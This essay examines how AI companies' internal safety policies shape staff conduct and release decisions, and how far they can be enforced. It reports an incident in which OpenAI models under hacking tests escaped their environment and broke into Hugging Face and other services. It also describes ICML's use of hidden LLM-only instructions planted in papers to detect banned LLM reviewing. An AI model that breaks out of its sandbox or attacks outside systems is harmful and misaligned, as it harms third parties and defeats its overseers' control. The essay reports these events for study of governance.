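# Internal policies at AI companies: how they shape conduct and how far they can be enforced without a contract

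## What internal policies are, and what makes a rule enforceable

An internal policy is a rule that a company adopts for its own conduct or its staff's, and that it can normally change on its own. Some internal policies are public, while others circulate only among employees. Every large firm has them, for matters such as expenses or the handling of customer data. AI companies have also written policies on when a product is too dangerous to release and who decides, questions that the law largely settles for aircraft and medicines. Legislators took up these questions later and drew on the companies' policies. *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, an analysis by the AI governance research centre GovAI, lists laws in California, New York and the European Union as examples.

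People disagree about whether these rules change what employees do and what companies release, and about whether anyone can make a company follow its own policy when it has signed no contract promising to. Both answers depend on the kind of rule, and "internal policy" covers very different documents.

### Four kinds of internal policy

The most discussed kind is the safety framework, a company's published policy on severe risks from its most capable models. For example, Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, calls its *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026) a "voluntary framework for managing catastrophic risks". The policy lists abilities that would call for stronger protection, such as helping someone with an undergraduate science degree make and use biological weapons. It also commits the company to publishing a Risk Report every three to six months. The chief executive and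 the Responsible Scaling Officer, the employee in charge of carrying out the policy, decide whether the risk assessment is good enough and how to proceed with development and deployment. If their case relies heavily on the argument that rival models pose much of the risk anyway, the board and a separate body of trustees, the Long-Term Benefit Trust, must also approve the report.

Release and review procedures determine who examines a model before the company decides whether to offer it to the public, offer it to selected users, delay it or withhold it. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework v2* sets out one such procedure. Staff run automated tests on each covered model and compile the results in a Capabilities Report. The Safety Advisory Group, a panel whose members OpenAI's leadership appoints for one-year terms, reads the report and either judges whether the model has reached a dangerous level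 of ability or asks for deeper tests. If the model has reached that level, the panel also reviews a report on the planned protections and makes a recommendation. The chief executive or a designee makes the final decision. Leadership may also decide without the panel, which in OpenAI's words cannot "filibuster", and the board may reverse the decision. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*, reported in August that OpenAI was rewriting the framework because it no longer fitted the systems the company was building.

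Staff rules cover employees' conduct, confidentiality and the raising of concerns. In March 2026 Anthropic (2026) posted an updated policy on reporting breaches of its Responsible Scaling Policy and protecting those who report them, a month after employees received it. The update added reporting channels and a way to ask informally whether something might be a violation. Under the main policy, staff may report anonymously, and a complaint about the Responsible Scaling Officer must go to at least one board member. These rules can conflict. A researcher who learns that a team skipped a safety test may have to keep it confidential under one policy while being encouraged to report it under another.

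Statements of principle are the loosest kind of internal policy. In its public policy agenda, OpenAI (2026) lists five core principles that it says shape how it builds AI, beginning with "Democratization". Staff may well take such a statement as a guide to what their leaders want, but it would be hard to identify a release that breaches it.

### How safety frameworks spread

METR, a non-profit that tests AI models for dangerous abilities, proposed the idea of a safety framework in 2023, and Anthropic published the first one on 19 September that year. It included a pause commitment, a promise to stop development and deployment if the company could not put adequate safeguards in place. Anthropic gave up the unconditional form of this commitment in February 2026. OpenAI (2023) followed in December with a trial version of its Preparedness Framework, and Google DeepMind published its Frontier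 Safety Framework the next spring.

At the AI Seoul Summit in May 2024, sixteen companies signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments, a voluntary promise to test their models for severe risks, take the necessary precautions and publish a framework explaining how. According to METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2024), only Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind already had detailed policies. Four more companies signed later.

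By December 2025, twelve companies had published frameworks. An expanded edition of the same study, METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025), adds Magic, Naver, Meta, G42, Cohere, Microsoft, Amazon, xAI and NVIDIA to the original three. An earlier METR index, *Frontier AI Safety Policies*, lists six signatories that had published no such framework, including Mistral AI and Zhipu AI. IBM had only summarised its existing practices, and Samsung had published a framework for AI that runs on its devices. Nine companies thus did what they had promised at Seoul or on joining later, though nobody knows how many would have done so without the promise.

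### What a safety framework contains

METR's comparison shows that the twelve documents are similar in outline. Nine of them set capability thresholds, which are levels of dangerous ability at which the company requires stronger safeguards. OpenAI uses two levels. In biology and chemistry, a model counts as "High" if it can give a novice meaningful help in creating a known threat, and OpenAI must then have sufficient safeguards before it deploys the model. A model counts as "Critical" if, for instance, it enables an expert to develop a highly dangerous new agent, and OpenAI then requires safeguards during development as well, whether or not it plans a release.

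Evaluations test whether a model has reached a threshold. Nine companies state when or how often they will run them. Microsoft, for example, repeats its first-stage assessment at least every six months. Seven companies commit to drawing out a model's full ability. This matters because a model that refuses dangerous requests during a test will look less capable than it is. OpenAI therefore tests versions that almost never refuse.

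Safeguards are measures that lower the risk, such as limits on access, monitoring of use, or protection against theft. All twelve companies describe safeguards for models in use, and eleven describe security for model weights, the learned numbers a thief would need to run a copy. Nine companies set conditions for halting deployment if safeguards are not ready, and eight do the same for halting development.

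The policies differ on who applies them. At Amazon, senior leaders make the go/no-go decision. Microsoft leaves it to executive officers or their delegates, Cohere's chief executive has delegated it to the chief scientist, and Meta refers to "a leadership team". Naver is unusual in giving the final decision to its board or the board's risk committee. In most cases, then, the people who judge whether a model is safe enough are also responsible for the company's commercial results.

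All twelve policies also have a clause for amending them, including the three that have no clause on halting a release. Anthropic's board approves changes in consultation with the Long-Term Benefit Trust. OpenAI's leadership decides after its Safety Advisory Group makes a recommendation. Magic needs its board's approval, with advice from outside experts, to raise the thresholds that trigger its obligations. None of the amendment clauses that METR quotes gives anyone outside the company a veto.

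METR checked only whether a part was present, whereas *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) grades twelve frameworks against 65 weighted criteria. Anthropic scored highest, at 34%, and Cohere lowest, at 8%; the median was 18%. The criteria come from established risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power, which makes them a severe standard for documents that companies began writing in 2023. But later versions have drawn similar criticism. *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026), published by the Future of Life Institute, an advocacy group that favours stricter control of AI, credits five leading developers with fuller frameworks as legal deadlines approached. It still finds that the frameworks have "weak teeth", with numerical thresholds, independent audits and clear decision authority sometimes missing.

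### Norms, pledges, contracts and statutes

Whether a rule can be enforced depends partly on what kind of rule it is, and internal policies are easy to confuse with other kinds of rules, such as norms. A norm is a pattern of conduct that people in a group follow because they expect others to follow it and to disapprove of breaches. It need not be written down, and a company can publish a rule without creating a norm, since staff may ignore the rule.

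A public pledge is a promise to outsiders, like the one at Seoul. The same sentence can be both a pledge and a policy. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025) describes the policy as "a public commitment" not to train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm without adequate protection. That commitment was an instruction to employees as well as an assurance to everyone else.

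A contract is an agreement in which each side gives or promises the other something in return, and which either side can ask a court to enforce. A statute is a law that a legislature passes, and it binds a company whether or not the company agrees.

In May 2026 OpenAI published its *Frontier Governance Framework* to meet the requirements of California's law and the European Union's code of practice for AI models. It kept a separate document, the Preparedness Framework, to describe its own approach, including practices that go beyond what the law demands. Anthropic also uses separate documents for legal requirements that exceed or differ from its policy. Anyone who wants to hold a company to a promise therefore has to check which document contains it. Even that may not settle whether the promise is binding, because OpenAI's legal document refers readers to the Preparedness Framework for details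 of how the company decides on deployment.

### Four questions about any rule

A rule is enforceable when some identified person can demand compliance and obtain a remedy or impose a penalty for breach. Its strength depends on who can demand compliance, before whom, with what remedy, and whether the company can change the rule alone. A right to insist on a rule gives little protection if the company can rewrite the rule the day before it would have broken it. Anthropic has put nine versions of its policy into effect since September 2023, five of them in 2026.

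| | Who can demand compliance? | Before whom? | With what remedy? | Can the company change it alone? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Norm** | Anyone in the group, informally | Colleagues | Disapproval, loss of standing | No; it changes as people's expectations change |
| **Internal policy** | Managers, against staff; the board, against managers | The company's own managers and board | Discipline or dismissal; reversal of a decision | Yes |
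| **Public pledge** | Nobody by right, though critics and governments can press | Public opinion | Damage to reputation | Yes, at some cost in trust |
| **Contract** | The other party | A court or arbitrator | Usually money, sometimes an order to perform | Not normally; the other party must agree |
| **Statute** | The official or other person whom the law names | A court or regulator | Fines, orders, sometimes damages | No; only the legislature can |

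These are the default answers, and particular laws can change them. For example, a court may find that a policy has become part of a contract, or a regulator may treat a false pledge as deception.

Internal policies are much easier to enforce against employees than against the company itself. Most American staff work under at-will employment, the default rule that either side may end the job at any time without giving a reason, so a manager can dismiss someone for breaching a policy and often needs no breach at all. If the company doesn't follow its own policy, only its directors have the power to insist that it does, and they may share the chief executive's view.

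All four questions also depend on the rule being definite enough to break. Much of the language in safety frameworks is too vague for that. xAI describes thresholds and procedures that it "may utilize". Google DeepMind "aims" to inform governments when a model poses a serious unmitigated risk to public safety. Anthropic says the goals in its Frontier Safety Roadmap, a public list of planned safety work, are "not hard commitments". Outsiders can criticise a company for missing such a goal, but no one can claim that it breached a rule.

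### One rule in four forms

Suppose an AI company has a rule requiring two weeks of outside testing before any release. A competitor has just announced a launch, and the chief executive wants to release after five days of testing.

If the rule is an unwritten habit, an engineer who objects can appeal only to custom. Colleagues may agree and think less of the chief executive. The outside testers, who are about to lose nine days, have no claim. People will also remember the habit differently, with some counting the two weeks from the day the testers first got access and others from the day they got the final version of the model. One advantage of a habit over a written rule is that nobody can repeal it by memo. Where skilled staff are hard to replace, their disapproval might stop the launch.

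If the company publishes the rule as a policy, the engineer can quote it in a report of noncompliance, the directors can ask why management ignored it, and a journalist can check whether the required number of days has passed. But the company can also shorten the period to five days, with whatever approval the policy's amendment clause requires, and post the new version on the morning of the launch.

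Real policies on outside testing give the company more discretion than the invented one. In its Preparedness Framework, OpenAI commits to having third parties evaluate a model only if it judges that the deployment warrants deeper testing, and only "when available and feasible". A launch with no outside testing could comply with that. OpenAI may do more in practice than the text requires. Its *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, from November 2026, describes a pilot in which METR and three other organisations assess the company's work under protocols that cover on-site access, dispute resolution and publication. To hold up a launch, however, testers would need a right that the company could not withdraw by itself.

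A contract can supply such a right, but how useful the right is depends on who signs the contract. If the testing organisation is the other party, it can sue, but its loss may amount to an unpaid fee, and recovering that money would be much easier than persuading a judge to block the release. A bank that buys access to the model might negotiate the same term and refuse to accept a model that had not gone through the full two weeks of testing. But the bank may want the model early, and the two companies can then agree to drop the requirement. The people whom an untested model might harm are not parties to either contract and usually cannot enforce it.

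If the rule is a statutory duty, it no longer depends on whether the chief executive or the customer is willing to wait. The company cannot amend it, and an official can seek a penalty. But the official must first learn of the breach and choose to act, and the company's lawyers may argue that a preview for selected customers is not a "release". The company might also accept a small fine in exchange for a nine-day lead over a competitor. Legislators can also take a middle course, as California's did in SB 53, by requiring large developers to comply with the frameworks they publish. Under such a law, a chief executive who ships after five days in violation of the company's published policy breaks the law, but may avoid doing so by first having the policy changed to five days and publishing a justification for the change.

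## How written rules change what staff do

Staff follow or break most company rules in small decisions that never reach the chief executive. An engineer decides whether to rerun a failed test before going home, or a product manager decides whether a change is big enough to need a review, usually with nobody watching. A written rule affects these decisions only if it has changed the person's situation or who holds the job. It may have changed what they expect of their colleagues, added a required step, given them something to cite in an argument, or made them afraid of punishment.

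### What colleagues expect of one another

In work discussed in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews' *Norms in the Wild*, the philosopher Cristina Bicchieri divides the expectations behind a norm into empirical expectations, about what others do, and normative expectations, about what others think people ought to do. People prefer to follow a norm only if they hold both. A norm of careful testing matters for an engineer who would skip a test if other teams did, but not for one whose conviction would lead them to test every model carefully even if nobody else did.

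A written rule can change what staff expect of one another. When a company sends a testing rule to all its staff, each engineer learns the rule and knows that everyone else has received it too. The engineer may then guess that other teams will comply and will resent any team that doesn't. If enough people act on that guess, they see one another complying and the guess comes true. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Social Norms* describes a family of theories that treat norms as self-fulfilling expectations of this kind.

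People often follow a rule even when it serves no purpose. *Why people follow rules* (Gächter, Molleman and Nosenzo, 2025) reports online experiments with 14,034 people. In the basic version, participants started with 20 units of money and lost one for every second they took to move a circle across a screen. The rule was to wait at a red light, although jumping it hurt nobody and carried no penalty. Between 55% and 70% of people waited, depending on the version, and waiting cost participants an average of 48% of what they could have earned. Among people who were asked about the task but had not done it, about 90% expected most people to consider jumping the light inappropriate, and the median guess was that 60% of participants would wait.

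The expectations were easier to weaken than to strengthen. In a further experiment, participants repeated the task while watching the recorded moves of up to six other people. Watching everyone obey made no significant difference to compliance. But when participants watched two or more people, seeing just one jump the light cut compliance by about eight percentage points, from a baseline of 77%. Participants who had watched others break the rule were also more likely to break it later, when alone again. Even after seeing all six others jump the light, 55% waited.

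One team that visibly skips a safety test and launches on time could therefore weaken a norm more than several compliant teams can strengthen it. This is an extrapolation, since the participants were strangers playing for small sums. An engineer with a launch deadline has much more to lose by waiting, but colleagues who will work together for years have more ways to make a rule-breaker uncomfortable. Secrecy can also weaken a norm, even if everyone follows the rule. If teams don't share their test results, none of them learns that the others comply, and an engineer under pressure may assume that they don't.

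### Required steps in routine work

A rule can also work without staff thinking about their colleagues' opinions. If the software that publishes a model will not run until someone attaches a test report, an engineer who has never read the testing policy will still produce a report.

Khojah, Mohamad and colleagues (2025), in *LLM Company Policies and Policy Implications in Software Organizations*, found several companies moving their rules into their tools in this way. They interviewed 11 managers at 11 organisations in Sweden, Switzerland, India and the Netherlands about policies on chatbots built on large language models (LLMs). The organisations were chatbot users in fields such as aviation and education, and the researchers relied on the managers' accounts without observing the engineers. Most of the companies announced their policy only by word of mouth, by email or in a company-wide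 message, and some reduced it to a line telling staff not to share confidential information. Managers at smaller companies said this worked well. Two companies recognised that developers tend to overlook documents on an intranet, so they put the policy in the chatbot's interface, where staff had to read it before getting access. An aviation company built its own chatbot, which prevents developers from uploading documents. An IT services company blocked outside chatbots with a firewall.

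Such controls don't depend on goodwill, but Khojah and colleagues warn that firewalls may hinder innovation or lead staff to find workarounds. Some managers admitted they had limited control over which tools engineers used on their own. Two companies responded by providing a safer chatbot as an alternative.

A required step can also come too late to change anything. For *Walking the Walk of AI Ethics* (2023), Ali, Christin and colleagues interviewed 25 people, most of them current or former members of responsible AI teams at technology companies, and spent about 40 hours at public talks and other events in the field. The interviewees said that product teams often consulted them after training a model and shortly before deploying it. A serious objection at that stage meant rushing to fix the product before the launch deadline, if it could be fixed at all. Reviews went better during the design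 phase, when a suggestion could still shape the product. The two-week testing rule from the previous section has the same weakness. If outside testers receive the model two weeks before an announced launch date, they deliver their findings when the company would find it hardest to delay.

The people a required step is meant to restrain may have the power to remove it. Before the energy company Enron collapsed, its directors used a procedure for exceptions to waive the conflict-of-interest rule in its code of ethics (Schell-Busey, 2009, *The Deterrent Effects of Ethics Codes for Corporate Crime*). They did this so that the chief financial officer could profit from transactions involving the company.

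### Something for a dissenter to cite

A written rule makes it easier and less personal for an engineer to ask for a launch to be delayed. The engineer need only point out that the required tests have not finished, and the manager has to justify an exception. Without the rule, the engineer needs evidence that the model is dangerous, and the manager can reply that the engineer is too cautious. *Does ACM's Code of Ethics Change Ethical Decision Making in Software Development?* (McNamara, Smith and Murphy-Hill, 2018) lists a reason for employees to decline unethical work among the recognised benefits a code of ethics can provide.

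An engineer can use a rule only if it is specific. Ali and colleagues report that when one ethics worker recommended tools for measuring whether a model treats different groups fairly, engineers asked what score they had to reach, 80% or 85%, and often there was no clear answer. A safety framework with a numerical threshold would settle such a question, but one worded as loosely as xAI's gives an engineer very little to quote.

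Employees who dissent also need to know what happened. Under OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, employees may request a summary of a model's test results and of the Safety Advisory Group's recommendation, with limits for highly sensitive information. Any employee may also report a suspected violation, and the summaries let them check the facts first. But *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* gives the framework only 25% for its speak-up culture, because the text guarantees neither anonymity nor freedom from retaliation.

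Written rules also need the support of someone with authority. The ethics workers whom Ali and colleagues interviewed mostly lacked the power to require changes before a launch. A former engineer said that sometimes no vice-president was willing to support the team when it got in the way of someone's product. Another interviewee said that arguing loudly for "more brakes" was risky. Many relied on persuasion instead. One rarely used the words "fairness" or "ethics" and instead offered to help product teams make a better product. Companies across the industry had by then published principles on fairness, but this person's avoidance of the word suggests that quoting those principles was not enough to win an argument.

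### Punishment and the chance of getting caught

Whether the threat of dismissal affects conduct depends a good deal on how likely staff think it is that anyone will notice a breach.

Gächter and colleagues tested this by adding a penalty to a version of their task in which jumping the light also cancelled a one-dollar donation to charity. A punished participant lost all the money from that round. When the chance of punishment was 10%, compliance stayed at about 62%, practically the same as with no punishment. When it was 90%, compliance rose to 78%. Average earnings explain much of the difference. If a participant who jumps the light and escapes punishment earns *E*, and the chance of punishment is *p*, jumping the light earns (1 − *p*)*E* on average. Waiting earns about 0.52*E*, because people who waited gave up about 48%. Jumping the light therefore earns more on average whenever *p* is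 below roughly one half, and even a harsh penalty changes the calculation little if people hardly expect to suffer it.

The International Conference on Machine Learning (ICML), one of the main conferences for AI research, offers a rare observed case of AI researchers breaking a rule they had accepted. For its 2026 meeting, ICML banned some reviewers from using LLMs at all in reviewing. It assigned this policy only to people who had chosen it or had said they would accept either of the two policies on offer. ICML had warned in *What's New in ICML 2026 Peer Review* that reviewers who failed in their duties might have all their own papers rejected.

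The organisers then hid instructions in each paper's file that only an LLM would see, telling it to include two phrases in the review. They drew the phrases at random from a list of 170,000, so the chance of any given pair was below one in ten billion. A person checked every flagged review. *On Violations of LLM Review Policies* (Agarwal, Dudik and colleagues, 2026) reports that 506 reviewers under the ban had used an LLM in 795 reviews. ICML rejected 497 papers as a result.

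Those 795 reviews were about 1% of all reviews at the conference, including those by people who were allowed to use LLMs, so the share among reviewers under the ban must have been higher. The true number of violations was probably higher too, because news of the hidden instructions was public for almost the whole review period and reviewers could easily get around them. The method may have caught only the most careless. These researchers were reviewing for a conference, not working for an employer, and the organisers had no comparison group without a penalty, so the figures can't show how many people the threat deterred. Still, several hundred people broke a clear, recent rule that they had explicitly agreed to, even though they could lose a publication for it.

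Punishment can also defeat the purpose of a rule if it leads staff to hide their mistakes. The chief executive of an education company told Khojah and colleagues that the company treated mistakes as a chance for everyone to learn and a sign that something was wrong with its training or policies. A safety team that needs to hear about failed tests early has good reason to take the same view.

### Who joins and who leaves

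A policy can make a company more careful by affecting who works there, even if it doesn't change any individual's behaviour. A researcher who worries about catastrophic risks may choose an employer with a strict safety framework, while one who finds such rules tiresome may go elsewhere. After a few years, the company employs more people who would run safety tests even if the policy didn't require them.

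A company can also keep a policy but lose the employees who would insist on it. Ali and colleagues interviewed "Dave" (a pseudonym), who had started the AI ethics work at a previous employer. He left after realising that if a problem emerged close to a launch, he would be the one to find it and would have to blow the whistle without any protection. Several interviewees thought that people from marginalised backgrounds faced more of this pressure, and mentioned the computer scientist Timnit Gebru's departure from Google.

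Recruiting people who support a policy is an unreliable way to secure compliance with it. Staff who joined because of a strict policy have the strongest reason to leave when the company relaxes it, and they are also the most likely to have objected. Rapid growth can have a similar effect if the new employees came for the salary or the technical work and have never thought much about the policy. Nobody in these interviews counted arrivals and departures, so the size of these effects at any AI company remains a guess.

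### Decoupling

In 1977 the sociologists Meyer and Rowan, in *Institutionalized Organizations*, gave a reason to expect all these failures even in well-run organisations. They argued that formal structures often spread because society has come to see them as the mark of a proper organisation. Adopting them brings an organisation legitimacy and resources, and improves its chances of survival, whether or not the structures help with the work.

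When the adopted rules get in the way of that work, the organisation would lose legitimacy by dropping them and efficiency by following them strictly. According to *Institutionalized Organizations*, the usual solution is decoupling, which means keeping the formal structure but letting daily activity depart from it. Close inspection would expose the gap, so members rely instead on what Meyer and Rowan call "a logic of confidence and good faith". They assume that everyone is doing the job properly and avoid looking too closely. This doesn't require cynicism. In an example from Ali and colleagues, a school principal may sincerely introduce a plan to improve teaching and then not be in the classroom to see whether teachers follow it.

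Later work distinguishes two forms of decoupling. In the first, practice departs from policy, as when a company requires two weeks of testing but its teams test for five days. In the second, staff follow the policy but it doesn't achieve its purpose, as when every team tests for the full two weeks but the tests can't detect the dangerous ability, or nobody acts on the results. An auditor who checks only compliance would catch the five-day tests but might approve the ineffective two-week tests.

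Ali and colleagues expected AI ethics to suffer mainly from this gap between practice and purpose. They drew on Bromley and Powell, who argue that the gap is more common where results are hard to measure, and that outside demands for transparency make it embarrassing for an organisation to ignore its own policy openly. Both points apply at least as well to safety frameworks. Companies publish these frameworks under close scrutiny and intend them to prevent catastrophes that are rare or have never occurred, so a year without a catastrophe is weak evidence that the tests were any good.

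The interviewees described a mixture of both forms. Product teams were mostly friendly and willing in principle, but launch deadlines came first, and companies judged staff by measures such as revenue or monthly users. One intern had to prove concretely that a safer design would save the company money, and never saw anyone do so. The same intern had three bosses in three months, which made it hard to learn what earlier teams had already tried. Academics had publicly criticised one company several times for racial bias in its algorithms, but a director there who worked outside the ethics field said he had never needed to consult its fairness team, because the company was well managed and ethical problems "rarely surface".

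These accounts come from a small, partly self-selected group. The researchers contacted more than 150 people, and many declined because of non-disclosure agreements or legal advice. Ethics workers may also blame their employers for recommendations that deserved to fail. The interviewees dealt mainly with fairness at large technology companies in 2022 or earlier. A safety framework, by contrast, usually names a senior executive who must approve a release, which is the kind of formal authority the interviewees said they lacked. Even so, launch pressure is unlikely to be weaker at a company racing to release the most capable model. The rules the interviewees described were not purely for show, since some of their recommendations changed products, but success depended heavily on whom they knew and how well they could persuade.

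### Experiments on codes of conduct

Unlike interviews, an experiment can show what the same staff would have done without a rule, because it gives the rule to some people and withholds it from others. The closest test for software developers is a study by McNamara and colleagues of 63 software engineering students and 105 American professionals with at least five years' experience. The rule they tested was the code of ethics of the Association for Computing Machinery (ACM), a professional body for computing.

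Each participant imagined starting work as a lead developer at a new company. The researchers told about half of them that the company's culture was based on strong ethical standards. They told the others that it was based on the ACM code, and showed them a short version with a link to the full text. Everyone then said what they would do in 11 situations drawn largely from real dilemmas, including one modelled on the Volkswagen emissions scandal, in which engineers had built software to cheat pollution tests. The code made no statistically significant difference in any situation, for students or for professionals. Leaving out the two students who had barely looked at the code did not change the result for students.

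In some situations the code had little room to make a difference. One question asked whether participants would download company data to a personal drive to work at home, or stay late at the office. Among professionals, about 84% chose to stay late, both with the code (41 of 49) and without it (47 of 56). Nearly all the professionals had also said that ethical behaviour was important for success in an organisation. But the code also had no detectable effect on other questions that divided people much more evenly. With groups of this size, the study could have missed a small effect.

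The study also tested little beyond the effect of reading a code. Participants had no colleagues to watch, no required step in their work and no penalty to fear, and they reported what they intended to do, which may differ from what they would do. Handing developers a general statement of ethics probably doesn't change their decisions much, but that conclusion doesn't necessarily apply to a specific testing rule that a manager checks. A side result suggests that concrete cases may be more memorable than principles. Nineteen students mentioned the Volkswagen scandal, and none of them said they would build the cheating software, whereas some of the other students said they would. But the researchers did not assign knowledge of the scandal at random, and students who follow the news may differ in other ways.

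Studies in other occupations have given mixed results, so researchers have combined them statistically in meta-analyses. In 2010 Kish-Gephart, Harrison and Treviño published one that drew on more than 30 years of research into unethical decisions at work. They found that merely having a code of conduct made no detectable difference, but that people made fewer unethical choices where the organisation enforced its code strongly.

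Schell-Busey's doctoral dissertation on corporate crime had reached a more favourable conclusion a year earlier. Its meta-analysis found that codes themselves had a significant positive effect on ethical decisions and behaviour, as did enforcement and support from top management. Both analyses support enforcement, so the case for it is stronger than the case for codes alone. Neither shows how much enforcement would change conduct at a given company, because an organisation that enforces its code may also hire more carefully or have better managers. *Good apples in good barrels*, a later study of code enforcement, adds that the pooled finding on enforcement rested on a limited number of studies.

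*Good apples in good barrels* also reports that conscientious people respond more strongly than others to enforcement of a code. This is slightly surprising, since one might expect enforcement to matter most for people who would otherwise cut corners. If the finding holds at AI companies, careful hiring and strict enforcement would reinforce each other, and a company could not safely drop enforcement just because it employs responsible people.

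### What it proves when staff cite the policy

Employees of AI companies may mention a safety framework in meetings, in launch documents and in public, even if it didn't change what they did.

Staff may cite a policy that did not change what they do. The most obvious explanation is that the company recruited people who already agreed with it. A researcher who joined to work on dangerous abilities would want to test for them under any policy, and the written policy gives that researcher a convenient way to describe the work. Citing it would then show shared beliefs, and removing it might change very little. Staff may also cite the policy after making a decision for other reasons. A team that postpones a launch because the model is slow or unreliable can truthfully say that it was completing its safety review. And where a launch form has a box for the relevant section of the policy, people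 will fill it in whether or not they considered the policy.

Rules can still affect people who already agree with them, though the objection about recruitment has merit. Every ICML reviewer under the ban on LLMs had either chosen or accepted it, yet several hundred broke it, presumably because an LLM saved time on a tedious task. A reminder, a required step or a real chance of getting caught could therefore help people keep a rule they support when they're under pressure. Recruitment can also be one of the policy's own effects. If careful researchers joined because of the framework, it influenced the company's conduct even if it didn't change theirs.

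Better evidence would come from cases where the policy required something staff would not otherwise have done. Suppose a company adds a rule that an independent team must repeat every safety test. If repeat tests were rare before the rule and routine afterwards, even on teams whose members had all joined earlier, recruitment could not explain the change. The evidence would be stronger if teams kept repeating tests close to a deadline, and if repeat tests stayed rare on teams the rule did not yet cover. A researcher would need records of what teams did, because employees who know what the policy requires will tend to say in interviews that they do it.

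There is no known published study of this kind from inside a frontier developer, including from 2025 and 2026. The research on conduct covers conference reviewers, anonymous online participants, developers answering hypothetical questions, and staff at companies that mostly use AI or had ethics teams before safety frameworks existed. The companies hold the most useful records, such as those showing when a team ran a test, who asked for an exception, and what happened next.

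*Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (2026) argues that independent assessors should be placed inside AI companies to examine how the companies use their own models, because judging the risks of that use requires access like an employee's. Pilots at Anthropic and OpenAI suggested that this was feasible and useful, though they were limited in scope and left out some safety-critical aspects of internal use. The pilots assessed how well the companies managed the risks of their models, not whether a policy changed what employees did. But embedded assessors could compare a team's records from before and after a rule took effect, if the company let them see both.

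## Whether safety policies change release decisions

Release decisions are the best public evidence on whether safety frameworks affect what companies do, because outsiders can see when a company releases a model and who may use it, but rarely see an engineer skip a test. Since 2025, Anthropic and OpenAI have each added costly safeguards to a model before releasing it, and each has kept a model from the general public. But cautious release decisions don't prove that a policy caused them, since a company that feared hackers, regulators or bad publicity might have done the same without a policy.

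### When a policy counts as the cause

It is reasonable to say that a policy caused a decision if four conditions hold. The policy existed before the decision, so managers can't have written it to justify a choice they had already made. It required something the company would not otherwise have wanted to do, such as delay a release or lose sales. The people who decided acted on the policy and, ideally, cited it in a statement at the time. Finally, the policy explains the outcome better than other motives do.

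A company's motives for a release decision are hard to separate, although dates are easy to check and costs can be estimated. It helps to compare two models that the company handled at the same time and under the same pressures, when only one had reached a capability threshold. If the company treated them differently, the shared pressures can't explain the difference. A policy may also change only part of a decision, such as when the model is released, who gets access or which safeguards are added, even if the company would have released the model anyway.

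### The Hugging Face incident and the release of Astra

In July 2026, OpenAI was testing the hacking ability of several models, with some of their usual refusals reduced, when the models got out of the test environment. They broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, and of four other services, according to *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (Forlini, 2026). OpenAI identified the models as GPT-5.6 Sol and a more capable, unreleased model. The company learned of the attack a week later.

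OpenAI immediately stopped running its most advanced models in research systems where they could execute code or use tools that reached the internet. It also paused reinforcement learning (training through trial and reward) for two weeks on the latest models it intended to release. Engineers used the time to better isolate the training systems and monitor more of what models did in them.

OpenAI was preparing to release Astra, a model that had played no part in the attack. On the night of 6 August, the company concluded from its tests and from expert assessments that Astra might be "Critical" in cybersecurity, the higher of the two levels in its Preparedness Framework. A model is Critical if it can find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-protected systems without human help, or plan and carry out new kinds of attack on such systems when given only a general goal. The next day, OpenAI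 said in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that it could not rule this out. It paused all work on Astra that did not yet meet stricter security requirements.

The two-week pause was over by 18 August, but OpenAI was still holding back its largest planned reinforcement learning run, which it restarted on 28 August. On 1 September, OpenAI confirmed the Critical rating in *Path to Astra* (2026) and judged its safeguards sufficient for release. Two days later it released the model as GPT-6 Astra, at first to a limited set of organisations and over the following days to all paying ChatGPT users.

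The most advanced cyber functions stayed restricted for longer. Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI to limit access to Astra model's advanced cyber features*, reported that OpenAI limited them to a small group of testers, including the US government and organisations protecting critical infrastructure. OpenAI planned to widen access once it was confident that the model could help defenders without helping attackers too much.

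These measures took time and computing power, and probably reduced OpenAI's sales. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) reports that monitoring required roughly 20% as much computing power as running the monitored models, though the figure varied a good deal between workloads. It also reports "great cost and delays to frontier research" but gives no total. Restricting defensive cybersecurity functions probably reduced sales because they were a critical source of revenue. Outside experts estimated that OpenAI used between $4 million and $15 million worth of computing to investigate the attack, but it would have borne that cost without any framework.

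### What the framework required and what managers chose

OpenAI took some of these steps because of the July attack and others because of Astra's rating. It mostly distinguishes between the two reasons in its statements.

| What OpenAI did | When | Reason it gave |
|---|---|---|
| Stopped running advanced models where they could execute code or use internet tools | Immediately after the July attack | The attack |
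| Paused reinforcement learning on its latest models for two weeks | After the attack | Securing its training systems |
| Monitored all reinforcement learning and evaluations with tools, for GPT-5.6 Sol and more capable models | In place by 18 August | Rising risks during development |
| Monitored every use of tools by Astra | From 7 August | Astra's possible Critical rating |
| Paused Astra work that lacked stricter controls | From 7 August | Astra's possible Critical rating |
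| Held back its largest training run | Until 28 August | Higher standards for training future versions of Astra |
| Limited access to advanced cyber functions | From release on 3 September | Preventing misuse of Astra |

The two-week pause was a management decision. GPT-5.6 Sol had only a "High" rating, which triggers requirements for release, and nobody had yet concluded that Astra might be Critical. A spokesperson told Forlini that Astra was late because "everything was paused after Hugging Face", and that the company then took extra time to make sure the launch was safe. The framework can explain only some of that extra time.

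The stronger evidence that the framework influenced OpenAI is that it treated Sol and Astra differently. OpenAI tightened its monitoring of both models during training and evaluation that August, but it monitored every use of tools only for Astra, a requirement it added after concluding that the model might be Critical. The July attack can't easily explain the difference, since Sol had taken part in it and Astra had not. The rule also predated the decision, since OpenAI had published the first version of the framework in December 2023. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), the safety report that accompanied the release, attributes safeguards on the model's internal use to the framework.

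OpenAI could plausibly have watched Astra more closely than Sol whatever Astra's rating, because Astra was more capable and the company had just lost control of one model. The framework still gave OpenAI a definition to test against and specified what would follow from the result. Without these, staff would have had to argue from scratch about how capable was too capable, when a launch was already near.

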